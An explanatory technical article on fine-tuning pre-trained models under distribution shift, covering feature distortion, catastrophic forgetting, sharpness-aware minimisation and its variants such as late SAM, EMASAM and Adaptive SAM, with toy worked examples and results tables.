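# Sharpness-aware minimisation and trust-region regularisers for fine-tuning pre-trained models that must work under distribution shift

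## Why fine-tuning can make a model worse on unfamiliar data

Fine-tuning takes a model already trained on a large and varied body of data (a pre-trained model) and trains it further on a smaller dataset for a particular task. This usually improves the model on that task, but it can also make the model worse on data unlike the fine-tuning set. Researchers have applied two families of training methods to fine-tuning in the hope that either can limit this damage. Sharpness-aware minimisation began as a general method for training neural networks. Trust-region regularisation comes from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), where it penalises large changes in a system's behaviour from one update to the next.

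A neural network computes its predictions from an input and a set of adjustable numbers called weights. The error measure used in training is called the loss. For a model that assigns probabilities to labels, the usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct label, which is 0.22 if that probability is 0.8 and 2.30 if it is 0.1. The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each weight increased. An optimiser moves the weights a small step in the direction opposite to the gradient and repeats this many thousands of times.

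In *TRAM*, Sherborne, Saphra and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned XLM-R, a language model pre-trained on text in many languages, to classify whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. The fine-tuning data consisted of 393,000 sentence pairs, all in English. After ordinary fine-tuning with the Adam optimiser, the model correctly classified 83.9% of new pairs in English, 78.3% in Spanish and 64.6% in Swahili.

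The new English pairs are in-distribution (ID) data because they come from the same source as the fine-tuning set. The Swahili pairs are out-of-distribution (OOD), and Swahili is a zero-shot language, meaning it appears in the test data but not in the fine-tuning data. Getting the right answer on OOD data is called OOD generalisation. *Sharpness-aware Fine-Tuning for OOD Detection*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, covers a different problem, OOD detection, which is deciding whether the model should make a prediction for an input at all.

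XLM-R could not do the labelling task in any language before fine-tuning, so the 19-point gap between English and Swahili does not by itself show that fine-tuning damaged the model. In a second experiment, which does show damage, Sherborne and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, an English language model, on mathematics papers and measured its perplexity on papers in mathematics and other subjects before and after. A perplexity of 36 means that the model is about as uncertain of the next word as if it had to pick from 36 equally likely ones. Perplexity fell from 27.6 to 11.4 on mathematics and from 30.9 to 20.1 on condensed-matter physics, but it rose from 35.8 to 44.2 on art and from 33.7 to 41.9 on philosophy. The average over the ten unseen subjects improved from 30.6 to 27.4, which hides the harm to individual subjects. Researchers call it catastrophic forgetting when a model loses earlier abilities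 as it trains on something new. A related term, representational collapse, refers to the loss of internal features that would have been useful for other tasks.

### Minor and major shifts

Physics and art behave differently here, and many researchers have studied which pattern is normal. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 varied image models and plotted each one's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy. On most pairs of datasets, the points fell close to a straight line once the axes were stretched near 0% and 100%. For 219 models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and tested on a careful re-creation of its test set, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation. Longer training, more data or different settings moved a model along the line but hardly ever off it. If this pattern were universal, improving ID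 accuracy would be enough to improve accuracy on unfamiliar data.

Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions, the clearest being Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which the model must spot tumours and the OOD images come from a hospital outside the training set. Models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on images from the new hospital.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) examined the same images more closely in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They took ten networks, froze everything except the last layer, and re-trained that layer for one to ten passes over the data, with ten random starts each. Within nearly every network, higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy. The range of ID accuracies was narrow and this pattern was sometimes hard to see, but it became obvious when they added models trained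 to rely on different features from one another. They also found inverse patterns, to varying degrees, on four of five further datasets.

Teney and colleagues attribute negative correlations between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy to spurious features, which are patterns that predict the label in the training data but mislead elsewhere. In the Waterbirds dataset, most photographs of waterbirds have water in the background, so a model can gain ID accuracy by relying on the water, but it then loses accuracy on birds photographed elsewhere. Teney and colleagues prove for a simple linear model that adding one such feature can lower the ID loss and raise the OOD loss. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data together with irrelevant "nuisance" features can also be enough to make the correlation negative.

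Earlier studies may have missed this trade-off because of how they selected and plotted their models. When Teney and colleagues kept only their models with ten passes of training and pooled all ten networks in one plot, the downward slopes disappeared and the points spread out vertically. Many studies go further and discard any model whose ID accuracy is below the best, which removes the models that would reveal a trade-off.

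Sherborne and colleagues call a shift minor when better ID performance goes with better OOD performance, and major when the two can move in opposite directions. For their GPT-2 models, the shift from mathematics to physics is minor and the shift from mathematics to art is major. One of the training methods they compared reached a perplexity of 10.3 on mathematics and 45.6 on art, while another did worse on mathematics (11.9) but better on art (44.1).

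These terms describe how a set of models behaves, not how far accuracy drops. Swahili accuracy is far below English accuracy, but the methods that did better in English mostly did better in Swahili too, so by this definition the shift looks minor. Teney and colleagues stress that no one can tell in advance which kind of shift a new task will bring. This affects how to read the evidence on any fine-tuning method, because researchers commonly use ID data to decide which version of a model to keep. That practice is harmless under a minor shift but can select the wrong model under a major one.

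### How a new output layer distorts the features beneath it

Spurious features in the data are one cause of poor performance on unfamiliar data. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, identified another in the fine-tuning process itself. A network's lower layers turn an input into features, and its last layer, the head, turns those features into an answer. A pre-trained model's head rarely fits the new task (XLM-R, for example, has no output for "contradicts"), so practitioners attach a new one with random weights. They can then train the whole network (full fine-tuning) or freeze the lower layers and train only the head (linear probing).

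A toy model that can be solved by hand shows what goes wrong. Each input is two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the right answer is always x₁ + x₂. Pre-training has produced one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, with b₁ = b₂ = 1, so the feature equals the right answer. The head is a single number v that multiplies the feature. The fine-tuning set contains one example, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, with the answer 1.

Linear probing keeps b₁ and b₂ fixed and reaches v = 1, which is correct for every possible input. Full fine-tuning from v = 0 changes v and b₁ together, because the gradient of each depends on the other. With very small steps, b₁² − v² stays at its starting value of 1, and training ends when the model fits its training example exactly, with v × b₁ = 1, v ≈ 0.79 and b₁ ≈ 1.27. b₂ does not change, because the training example has x₂ = 0 and the gradient of b₂ is therefore zero. On the unfamiliar input x₁ =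 0, x₂ = 1, the model outputs 0.79 instead of 1. If v had started at 2, the output would have been 1.82.

Fine-tuning can cause feature distortion, in which the features change in the directions that the fine-tuning data cover but not in the others, and the head then fits only the changed ones. Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for two-layer linear networks. Full fine-tuning does worse than linear probing on out-of-distribution (OOD) data at every point in training if the pre-trained features are good, the OOD data extend outside the directions covered in training, and the head starts at random or at zero. Stopping early therefore does not solve the problem.

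They then tested real image networks on ten distribution shifts and tried a compromise that trains the head first, then the whole network.

| Method | Average ID accuracy | Average OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Linear probing was more accurate than full fine-tuning on eight of the ten OOD sets. Three of them, with gaps of 24, 18 and 18 points, account for much of its average advantage. Full fine-tuning did better on the other two, which were re-creations of the original test data, scoring 92.3% to 82.7% on one of them. It also did better on a set of animal photographs (71% against 66%) when Kumar and colleagues used a weaker pre-trained model. The theory predicts both reversals, since it assumes good features and a large shift.

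The direct check on the mechanism is less decisive. On the animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features of ID images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of OOD images by 0.0167. The ID features moved farther, as predicted, but only by about 13%, whereas in the toy model the unfamiliar direction does not move at all. The effect of training the head first is more persuasive, since it cut both movements to around 0.001 and gave the best OOD accuracy.

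Later work confirms that full fine-tuning can damage a model, but suggests that the random head is not the only cause. In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness After Fine-Tuning*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on each of eight variants of ImageNet in turn and tested them on the other seven. Every model started with a head already trained on ImageNet's labels, so none had a random head. Even so, full fine-tuning lowered the OOD accuracy of a model pre-trained on two billion images by an average of 38 points, while linear probing lowered it by 2. Training the head before full fine-tuning barely helped, as accuracy still fell by 37 points. A model of the same design pre-trained only on ImageNet gained about a point from full fine-tuning. Small fine-tuning sets were a major factor. The model pre-trained on two billion images lost more accuracy when it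 was fine-tuned on fewer images per class. GPT-2's losses on art and philosophy also occurred without a random head, because a language model keeps its old output layer when it is fine-tuned on more text.

The choice of optimiser also affects OOD accuracy. *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD* (2022) compares plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with AdamW, a variant of Adam, on five shifts. One widely used image model averaged 67.9% OOD with SGD and 76.0% with AdamW. Freezing the model's first layer, under 1% of its weights, raised the SGD result to 75.9%, which suggests that SGD had been over-training that layer. Hwang and colleagues used SGD throughout, so part of their 38 points may be due to the optimiser. The learning rate may also contribute. *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Models on Out-of-distribution Generalization* reports that small learning rates are critical for good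 OOD results, though Hwang and colleagues still saw forgetting at a much smaller rate. A comparison of fine-tuning methods therefore needs a well-tuned ordinary optimiser as its baseline. Otherwise, a new method may appear better only because it compensates for a bad setting.

### Smooth in the weights or smooth in the predictions

If fine-tuning does harm by changing a model too much or too abruptly, a natural remedy is to encourage smoothness. We can do this in two places, each of which needs its own measure of smoothness.

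Sharpness measures how much a small change in the weights can raise the training loss. If L(θ) is the training loss at weights θ, sharpness is the largest value of L(θ + ε) − L(θ) over all changes ε no longer than a chosen radius ρ. For example, a model with a single weight w and loss w² has its minimum at w = 0, and with ρ = 0.1 the sharpness there is 0.01. If the loss were 100w², the sharpness would be 1. Sharpness-aware methods look for weights where sharpness is low, a property called flatness.

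The usual measure of how far one model's predictions are from another's is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their probability distributions. For distributions p and q, it is the sum over all labels of p × ln(p/q). Suppose that for some sentence pair an earlier version of XLM-R gave the three labels probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the current version gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The divergence of the first set from the second is 0.085 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Swapping the distributions changes it slightly, to 0.092, and it is zero only when they match. A trust region is the set of models whose predictions are within a chosen divergence of a reference model's predictions, and trust-region regularisers penalise a model for leaving that set.

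A large change in the weights can leave the predictions unchanged. In the toy model, setting v = 2 and b₁ = b₂ = ½ gives the same predictions as setting all three to 1. A small change in the weights can also shift the predictions a lot. If a feature takes values in the thousands, changing its weight in the head by 0.01 shifts the prediction by tens.

### Why flatness might help

A trust region keeps a fine-tuned model's predictions near those of the pre-trained model, so it has less opportunity to forget. The argument for flatness is less direct. In *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (1994), Hochreiter and Schmidhuber described a flat minimum as a large connected region of weights that all have similarly small error. They argued that weights in such a region need only a few digits each, so the network takes fewer bits to describe and, by the minimum description length principle,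 should overfit less.

Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) took up that argument in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* and illustrated it with the picture most people now have in mind. The training loss is a curve over the weights, and the test loss is much the same curve shifted slightly to one side. The shift barely changes the loss at the bottom of a wide valley but raises it substantially at the bottom of a narrow one. In the single-weight example, shifting the curve by 0.1 raises the loss at the old minimum by 0.01 for w² and by 1 for 100w².

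Keskar and colleagues also took measurements, training six networks with either 256 examples per step or a tenth of the training set per step. Large batches gave lower test accuracy on all six (57.8% against 63.1% on one) and minima that were roughly 10 to 100 times sharper by their own measure. But this is a correlation, and they offered their explanation as a conjecture that the data supported. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) also treats it as a hypothesis. *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), a survey, cites later experiments that trace the accuracy gap to too few weight updates.

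All of those test sets also came from the same distribution as the training data. That flatness protects against a change of distribution is a further hypothesis, which assumes that new data shift the loss surface without changing its shape. The toy model shows how that assumption can fail. Its training loss does not depend on b₂, so the loss surface is flat in that direction at any radius. But the model's output on the unfamiliar input is v × b₂, so an error in b₂ that has no effect on the training loss still affects the prediction.

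## How sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) takes a step

Arguments for flat minima date from the 1990s, but earlier measures of sharpness were impractical to compute while training a large network. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) proposed SAM, which needs only two gradients per update.

Write w for all the network's weights together and L(w) for the training loss. SAM looks for weights where the highest loss within a distance ρ is low:

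minimise over w: the maximum of L(w + ε) over all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

The change ε is called the perturbation, and ‖ε‖ is its length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The maximum equals L(w) plus the sharpness, so SAM minimises their sum. Foret and colleagues also add λ‖w‖², a standard penalty on large weights. Their neighbourhood is a ball, which treats every weight alike, whereas Adaptive SAM and Fisher SAM use other shapes.

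### From the worst case to one gradient

Finding the true maximum would mean searching a space with millions of dimensions at every update. Over a short enough distance, though, the loss surface is close to a plane, so L(w + ε) is roughly L(w) + ε·∇L(w), where ∇L(w) is the gradient and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. For a fixed length of ε, this is largest when ε points the same way as the gradient. The nudge is therefore

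ε = ρ∇L(w) / ‖∇L(w)‖

Dividing by the gradient's length makes the nudge exactly ρ long, whether the slope is steep or gentle.

SAM then needs the gradient of L(w + ε), which it also approximates. Changing w shifts the point w + ε directly and also changes ε, which depends on the gradient at w. The change in ε adds a term containing the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Foret and colleagues drop this term to save computation and keep only the gradient at w + ε. When they restored the term for one image network, its test error rose, and they could not explain why.

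The whole algorithm is short:

1. Draw a batch of training examples.
2. At w, run a forward pass (which computes the model's outputs and loss) and a backward pass (which computes the gradient, g).
3. Compute the nudge, ε = ρg/‖g‖.
4. Add ε to the weights.
5. Run a second forward and backward pass on the same batch at w + ε, which gives a new gradient, g′.
6. Subtract ε, so that the weights are back at w.
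7. Move the weights to w − ηg′, where η is the learning rate, or give g′ to an optimiser such as Adam in place of the usual gradient.

An ordinary update takes one forward and one backward pass. SAM takes two of each, and the second pair cannot start until the first has finished. In *Temperon*, Mastromichalakis (2026) found that fine-tuning a language model with SAM took 1.97 times as long as with ordinary training.

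### A step with two weights

For example, the loss ½(10w₁² + w₂²) is ten times more curved along w₁ than along w₂. At w = (0.1, 1), the gradient is (10 × 0.1, 1) = (1, 1), with length 1.414. With ρ = 0.05, SAM nudges each weight by 0.05/1.414 ≈ 0.035. The nudged point is (0.135, 1.035), and the gradient there is about (1.354, 1.035).

An ordinary step with a learning rate of 0.05 goes from (0.1, 1) to (0.05, 0.95). The SAM step goes to (0.032, 0.948), moving further mainly along w₁, where the curvature is higher. The extra gradient is the curvature multiplied by the nudge, which is 10 × 0.035 along w₁ but only 1 × 0.035 along w₂. This is how SAM responds to curvature without computing a second derivative. The term that SAM drops would have added (0.056, −0.006) to the gradient, turning the step slightly more towards w₁.

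Near a minimum, the fixed length of the nudge can make SAM overshoot. If w₂ = 0 and w₁ = 0.01, an ordinary step halves w₁ to 0.005. SAM uses the gradient at w₁ = 0.06, which is six times larger, and moves w₁ to −0.02. After a few more steps, w₁ alternates between about 0.017 and −0.017 and never reaches zero. Si and Yun (2023), in *Practical Sharpness-Aware Minimization Cannot Converge All the Way to Optima*, prove that when SAM trains on random batches with a fixed ρ, an error of order ρ² can remain however long training lasts.

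SAM's continued movement can lead it to flatter minima. Si and Yun compare the paths of SAM and gradient descent on the loss (xy − 1)², which is zero wherever xy = 1. At these minima, the two curvatures add up to 2(x² + y²), which is smallest at x = y = 1. Gradient descent stops at a nearby minimum, while SAM keeps moving along the curve of minima towards the flattest one, (1, 1).

### How close one gradient comes to the worst case

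In the two-weight example, we can find the true worst nudge and compare it with SAM's. The angles below are measured from the steep w₁ axis, and the second column uses a radius ten times larger.

| | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the ordinary gradient (and of the nudge) | 45° | 45° |
| Direction of the SAM gradient | 37° | 17° |
| Direction of the worst nearby point | 36° | 10° |
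| Rise in loss at SAM's nudged point | 0.0776 | 1.39 |
| Largest rise within the radius | 0.0785 | 1.80 |

SAM's nudge raises the loss by 99% of the largest possible amount at the small radius and by 78% at the large one. At both radii, the SAM gradient points closer to the worst point than the ordinary gradient does, which helps explain why it makes sense to measure a gradient in one place and apply it in another.

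Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, observed the same ordering in a real network. They mapped the loss around the weights of ResNet-18, an image network, at various stages of training. The SAM gradient generally pointed nearer to the worst point than the ordinary gradient did, but it was often inaccurate, and its accuracy varied a lot during training. They also proved that, for a bowl-shaped quadratic loss, the loss beyond some distance is higher along the SAM gradient than along the ordinary one (unless the two are parallel), and that it is higher still along some weighted combination of the two.

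Taking several short uphill steps instead of one long step finds a worse point but barely changes accuracy. Foret and colleagues tried up to five steps. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the test error was 2.77% with either one step or five. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it fell from 16.72% with one step to 16.60% with five. Tiwary and Aananth (2024), in *1st-Order Magic*, also found almost no change in accuracy. By a common measure of sharpness, their multi-step models ended up about twice as sharp as the one-step model, although results varied widely between runs.

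Chen and Zhou offer a geometric explanation. A path of several uphill steps can curve, so the last gradient is computed at a point well off to one side and may give a poor direction when applied back at w. Their alternative, XSAM, measures the loss in several directions at a fixed distance and moves away from the direction where it is highest. It adds about 1% to SAM's training time on ResNet-18, and they report better accuracy than SAM in all their tests. Still, the multi-step results make it doubtful that SAM's gains come simply from minimising its stated objective well.

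The direction of the nudge seems to matter. Tiwary and Aananth replaced the nudge with a random one of the same length and reached 82.3% on CIFAR-100, between SGD's 81.2% and SAM's 83.5%. They took the SGD and SAM figures from Foret and colleagues rather than running those methods themselves. In the more recent *Probing SAM Perturbations Through Statistical Replay* (2026), SAM's validation accuracy was 80.3% to 80.7% across three runs, while random nudges gave less than 77%, no better than plain SGD.

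### The bound behind the method

Foret and colleagues motivate their objective with a PAC-Bayes bound, a type of theorem that limits, with a chosen probability, how badly a model can do on new data. Suppose that the n training examples are independent draws from a distribution D, that the network has k weights and that the loss lies between 0 and 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

expected loss on D ≤ max L(w + ε) + √( [k ln(1 + (‖w‖²/ρ²)(1 + √(ln n / k))²) + 4 ln(n/δ) + Õ(1)] / (n − 1) )

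The left side is the average loss over all data from D, including examples the model has never seen. The first term on the right is the SAM objective, the worst training loss within the radius. The square root is an allowance for overfitting. Inside it, the term with k grows with the number of weights and with their size relative to ρ. A larger radius therefore shrinks the allowance but raises the first term. The term 4 ln(n/δ) grows when the bound must hold with greater certainty, and Õ(1) stands for smaller remaining terms. Dividing by n − 1 makes the allowance shrink as the training set grows. The theorem also requires that random noise in the weights does not lower the expected loss on D, which is plausible for a finished model but not for arbitrary weights.

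For real networks, the bound is too loose to be informative. The proof shows that its right side exceeds 1, and so rules nothing out, once ‖w‖² is larger than ρ²(e^(4n/k) − 1). WideResNet-28-10, an image network that Foret and colleagues used, has about 36 million weights (k), and CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images (n). With ρ = 0.1, the bound rules nothing out unless ‖w‖ is below about 0.007, and working networks have much larger norms.

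The proof first bounds the loss using the average over random nudges, then replaces that average with the maximum, which makes the bound looser. By this reasoning, random nudges should work at least as well as the worst one, but the experiments above mostly favour nudges in the gradient's direction.

For fine-tuning under distribution shift, the bound's main limitation is that it covers only new data from D, the same distribution the training data come from. It has no term for data from any other distribution, so even a tight version would guarantee nothing about OOD accuracy.

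The toy model of fine-tuning from the previous section shows that a flatter solution need not do better on unfamiliar inputs. Its training loss is (v × b₁ − 1)², which has the same form as Si and Yun's example, so SAM drifts towards the flattest solution, v = b₁ = 1. As before, b₂ keeps its pre-trained value. If that value is 1, the output on the unfamiliar input is v × b₂ = 1, which is correct. But suppose pre-training had produced a feature twice as large, with b₁ = b₂ = 2. The right head would then be v = ½, but SAM would still drift towards v = b₁ = 1, and the output would approach 2 instead of 1. Ordinary fine-tuning from v = 0 would give 0.97. The two cases can't be distinguished from the training data.

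### Nudges from small batches

The derivation defines the nudge over the whole training set, but the algorithm computes it from one batch. When several processors split a batch, each normally computes a nudge from its own share, and they then average the resulting gradients. Foret and colleagues call sharpness measured this way m-sharpness, where m is the number of examples used to compute each nudge. In their tests on CIFAR-10, smaller values of m tended to give lower test error. Sharpness measured with a small m also predicted the gap between training and test performance better than sharpness measured over the full training set.

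*Unveiling m-Sharpness Through the Structure of Stochastic Gradient Noise* (Luo, Harandi and colleagues, 2025) reports that SAM brings little or no improvement in generalisation when the nudge is computed from the full training set, even though this is the version that the theory describes.

Suppose there are two training examples, whose gradients at some w are +1 and −1. The average gradient is zero, so a full-batch nudge has no slope to follow, while a nudge computed from either example alone follows a slope of size 1. SAM with m = 1 therefore favours weights where each example's gradient is small over weights where large gradients cancel.

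Luo and colleagues make this precise for a variant of SAM that multiplies the gradient by ρ without first scaling it to unit length. To a good approximation, that variant minimises

L(w) + (ρ/2)‖∇L(w)‖² + (ρ/2m) × (variance of the individual examples' gradients)

The last term disappears with a full-batch nudge, and halving m doubles its weight. Near a minimum, this variance is close to the sum of the curvatures in all directions, so penalising it is roughly the same as penalising sharpness.

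In *VASSO*, Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2025) dispute that variance is the reason SAM helps. When they computed the nudge from a different random batch of the same size, SAM's advantage over SGD nearly vanished. Adding noise to the gradient behind the nudge also made results worse. They conclude that a noisy nudge is a defect, since a nudge that raises the loss on one batch may lower it on others. However, Luo and colleagues' derivation would predict the result with a different batch, because the variance term arises only when the same examples supply both the nudge and the final gradient. With separate batches, the random variations are independent and average out, which leaves the same penalty as a full-batch nudge.

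Li and colleagues also trained a translation model on the IWSLT-14 dataset, and its quality fell as m got smaller, even with a carefully tuned ρ. Whether small m helps may therefore depend on the task or the type of network.

Two researchers who both report "SAM with ρ = 0.05" may have run different methods, because the number of images used to compute each nudge, m, can depend on the hardware. Foret and colleagues split batches of 256 CIFAR images across eight processors, so each nudge came from 32 images. In one of their fine-tuning set-ups, they split 1,024 images across 64 processor cores, or 16 per core. The same code on a single processor would compute one nudge from the whole batch. Reproducing a small m on a single processor means processing the pieces one after another, which is slower.

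### The original results

Foret and colleagues trained WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs (passes over the training data), with random flips and crops of the images as the only augmentation. Test error, averaged over five runs, fell from 18.8% with SGD to 16.5% with SAM. Because SAM needs twice as much computation per epoch, they also trained SGD for 400 epochs and reported the better of its two results, so extra computation alone does not explain the gain. The gain was smaller when the network already had strong regularisation. For their best model on CIFAR-100, error fell only from 10.6% to 10.3%.

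SAM also lowered curvature in another WideResNet, where the largest curvature at the end of training was about 24 without SAM and 1.0 with it.

The fine-tuning experiments started from two image networks, EfficientNet-b7 and EfficientNet-L2, which is larger and was pre-trained on more data. SAM lowered the error of both on all nine datasets. The table gives test error for five of them.

| Dataset | b7, no SAM | b7, SAM | L2, no SAM | L2, SAM |
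|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 8.15% | 6.80% | 5.80% | 4.82% |
| Flowers | 1.16% | 0.63% | 0.40% | 0.35% |
| Cars | 5.94% | 5.18% | 4.93% | 4.04% |
| CIFAR-100 | 7.68% | 7.44% | 4.07% | 3.92% |
| ImageNet | 15.30% | 15.14% | 11.80% | 11.39% |

The improvements are consistent, though some are small. However, all of these tests are ID, with test images from the same collection as the fine-tuning data. The paper's closest test of a mismatch between training and test data is an experiment with wrong labels. When 80% of CIFAR-10's training labels were randomised, accuracy on correctly labelled test images was 26.2% with SGD and 77.9% with SAM, but the training and test images still came from the same distribution.

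The fine-tuning gains do not always carry over to text, even on ID data. Mastromichalakis fine-tuned RoBERTa, an English language model, on four small tasks from the GLUE benchmark, with five runs of each. With ρ = 0.05, the default radius from image experiments, SAM did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on all four tasks, and the average score fell from 80.5 to 79.5, so this default is evidently not safe to copy. Smaller radii removed the damage but produced no gain.

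### Saving SAM for the end of training

If SAM's main effect is to choose among minima, it may not be needed until training is near a minimum. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Efficiently Selects Flatter Minima Late in Training*, trained image networks with SGD and switched to SAM for the last few epochs. For a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, one to five final epochs of SAM gave nearly the same test error as SAM throughout, and the final weights were about as flat. The reverse order, with SAM for the first 80% of training and SGD for the rest, left a substantial gap from SAM throughout.

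They describe two phases after the switch. SAM first leaves the minimum that SGD had found, and very quickly, because that minimum is too sharp to hold it. It then settles at a flatter point in the same valley. Their theory uses a simplified SAM in which ρ multiplies the gradient, as in Luo and colleagues' variant. Let S be the sum of the squared entries of the Hessian at a minimum. SGD can remain there only if S is below some limit c, which depends on the batch size and the learning rate η. For SAM the condition becomes

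S × (1 + (ρ/η)² × S/c) ≤ c

If ρ equals η, for instance, S can be at most 0.62c. A minimum right at SGD's limit is then unstable under SAM.

Mastromichalakis repeated the comparison on four image datasets, using SAM only in the last 57 of 100 epochs. Late SAM matched full-time SAM on three of them and beat it on CIFAR-10 (96.9% against 96.7%). A single pre-training run of GPT-2 with SAM only in the last 30% of steps reached a perplexity of 27.25, against 27.39 for full-time SAM and 27.61 without SAM. It took 29% less time than full-time SAM.

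Zhou and colleagues suggest fine-tuning a pre-trained model by training it with SAM for a few epochs. Their experiments do not quite test this, because the SGD phase had already fitted the same images. In fine-tuning, the model was pre-trained on different data and often has a new head, so it may start some way from any minimum of the new loss. On the GLUE tasks, where full-time SAM did harm, using SAM only for the last 30% of fine-tuning gave an average of 80.9, slightly above the 80.5 without SAM. Mastromichalakis attributes the advantage of late SAM over full-time SAM partly to its doing less harm, and most of that advantage shrank or disappeared at a smaller radius.

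### Replacing the second backward pass

Late SAM still pays double for each step on which it runs. Ratchatorn and Tanaka (2026), in *EMASAM*, remove the extra cost by choosing the nudge without a gradient. Their method keeps an exponential moving average (EMA) of the weights, a running average in which recent values count most. After each update, the average w̄ becomes 0.99w̄ + 0.01w. The nudge starts from the average and points towards the current weights:

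ε = ρ(w − w̄) / ‖w − w̄‖

One forward and one backward pass at w̄ + ε give the gradient that updates w, and the averaged weights w̄ serve as the finished model. The idea is that the current weights are less stable than their average, so moving from the average towards and past them is a mild substitute for moving uphill. However, the formula does not measure the loss. The difference w − w̄ is a sum of recent updates, so ε points in the direction training has recently moved, which is uphill only if training has overshot. The radius is also not comparable with SAM's. Ratchatorn and Tanaka use ρ = 2, compared with 0.05 for SAM.

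Their tests, again all ID, include a useful control, the moving average with no nudge.

| Network and dataset | Ordinary training | SAM | Moving average only | EMASAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 77.21% | 79.41% | 81.50% | 82.34% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 81.50% | 84.05% | 81.96% | 82.96% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.45% | 76.71% | 76.51% | 76.87% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 69.16% | 71.19% | 71.04% | 72.00% |

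EMASAM beat SAM in three of these four cases with about half as many passes. In the first and last rows, however, most of its gain over ordinary training came from averaging alone, and the nudge added about one point. On WideResNet-28-10, EMASAM trailed SAM by about a point, and a simpler way to save computation, using SAM on a random half of the steps, did about as well (83.03%). A random nudge of the same length cut ViT-B/16's accuracy to 46.67%, so the direction from the average to the current weights carries some useful information, even though the loss does not rise fastest in that direction.

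## Adaptive SAM and Fisher SAM: changing the shape of the neighbourhood

SAM searches a ball around the current weights, so it allows the same change to a weight of size 10 as to a weight of size 0.05. A change of 0.05 hardly affects the first but can reduce the second to zero. Adaptive SAM and Fisher SAM replace the ball with an ellipsoid, which is wider in some directions than in others. Both methods respond to an objection to sharpness as a measure.

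### One function with many sharpness values

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) raised the objection in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Multiplying all the weights that lead into a layer of ReLUs by 10 makes the layer's output ten times larger, and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 cancels the change. The network makes the same predictions on every input, but its sharpness has changed.

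The loss (xy − 1)² from the previous section shows this with only two weights. It is zero at (1, 1) and at (10, 0.1), and the model's output, xy, is 1 at both points. The curvature across the valley is 2(x² + y²), which is 4 at the first point and 200 at the second. Within a radius of 0.05, the loss can reach 0.005 around (1, 1) and 0.25 around (10, 0.1), nearly fifty times as much.

Dinh and colleagues prove that rescaling a ReLU network can make the largest curvature at almost any minimum arbitrarily high. Rescaling can also raise worst-case sharpness. If we shrink the first layer until its norm equals the search radius and enlarge the next layer to compensate, a perturbation within that radius can set the first layer to zero. The network then gives every input the same output, so its loss is high. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's measure, the volume of the region with similar error, fails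 in the opposite way, because that volume is infinite around every minimum. Rescaling did not undermine one measure, a version of Keskar and colleagues' sharpness that searches only a random subset of directions.

This rules out a general law that flatter networks generalise better. Sharpness may still be informative among the networks that training actually produces, and Dinh and colleagues acknowledge that minima that generalise well have tended to be flatter in experiments. SAM still faces a practical problem, because two pre-trained models with identical predictions may need different values of ρ.

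*A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) gives an early remedy, which is to multiply the curvature by the squared length of the weights. In the two-weight example, the curvature along x is 2y² at a minimum. Multiplying it by x² gives 2(xy)², which is 2 at every minimum.

### Adaptive SAM: nudges in proportion to the weights

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, built a similar correction into the training method. Adaptive SAM (ASAM) limits the relative change in the weights:

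√( (ε₁/w₁)² + (ε₂/w₂)² + … ) ≤ ρ

Adaptive sharpness is the largest rise in the loss within this limit. More generally, the limit can be written as ‖T⁻¹ε‖ ≤ ρ, where T is a diagonal matrix with diagonal entries |w₁|, |w₂| and so on. Kwon and colleagues call T⁻¹ a normalisation operator, meaning that it cancels any rescaling A of the weights that leaves the loss unchanged. This requires T′⁻¹A = T⁻¹, where T′ is the matrix for the rescaled weights Aw.

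Adaptive sharpness is invariant to any rescaling A of the weights that leaves the function unchanged. Each nudge ε around w corresponds to a nudge Aε around Aw, and the loss is the same at w + ε and Aw + Aε. The two nudges also have the same relative size, because A multiplies each weight and its nudge by the same number. The two neighbourhoods therefore contain the same losses and have the same maximum. For example, with ρ = 0.05, adaptive sharpness is 0.005 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

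To find the nudge, write ε = Tu, where u holds the relative changes. The loss rises by about u·(T∇L), which is largest when u points along T∇L. Multiplying by T again converts the relative changes back into ordinary ones:

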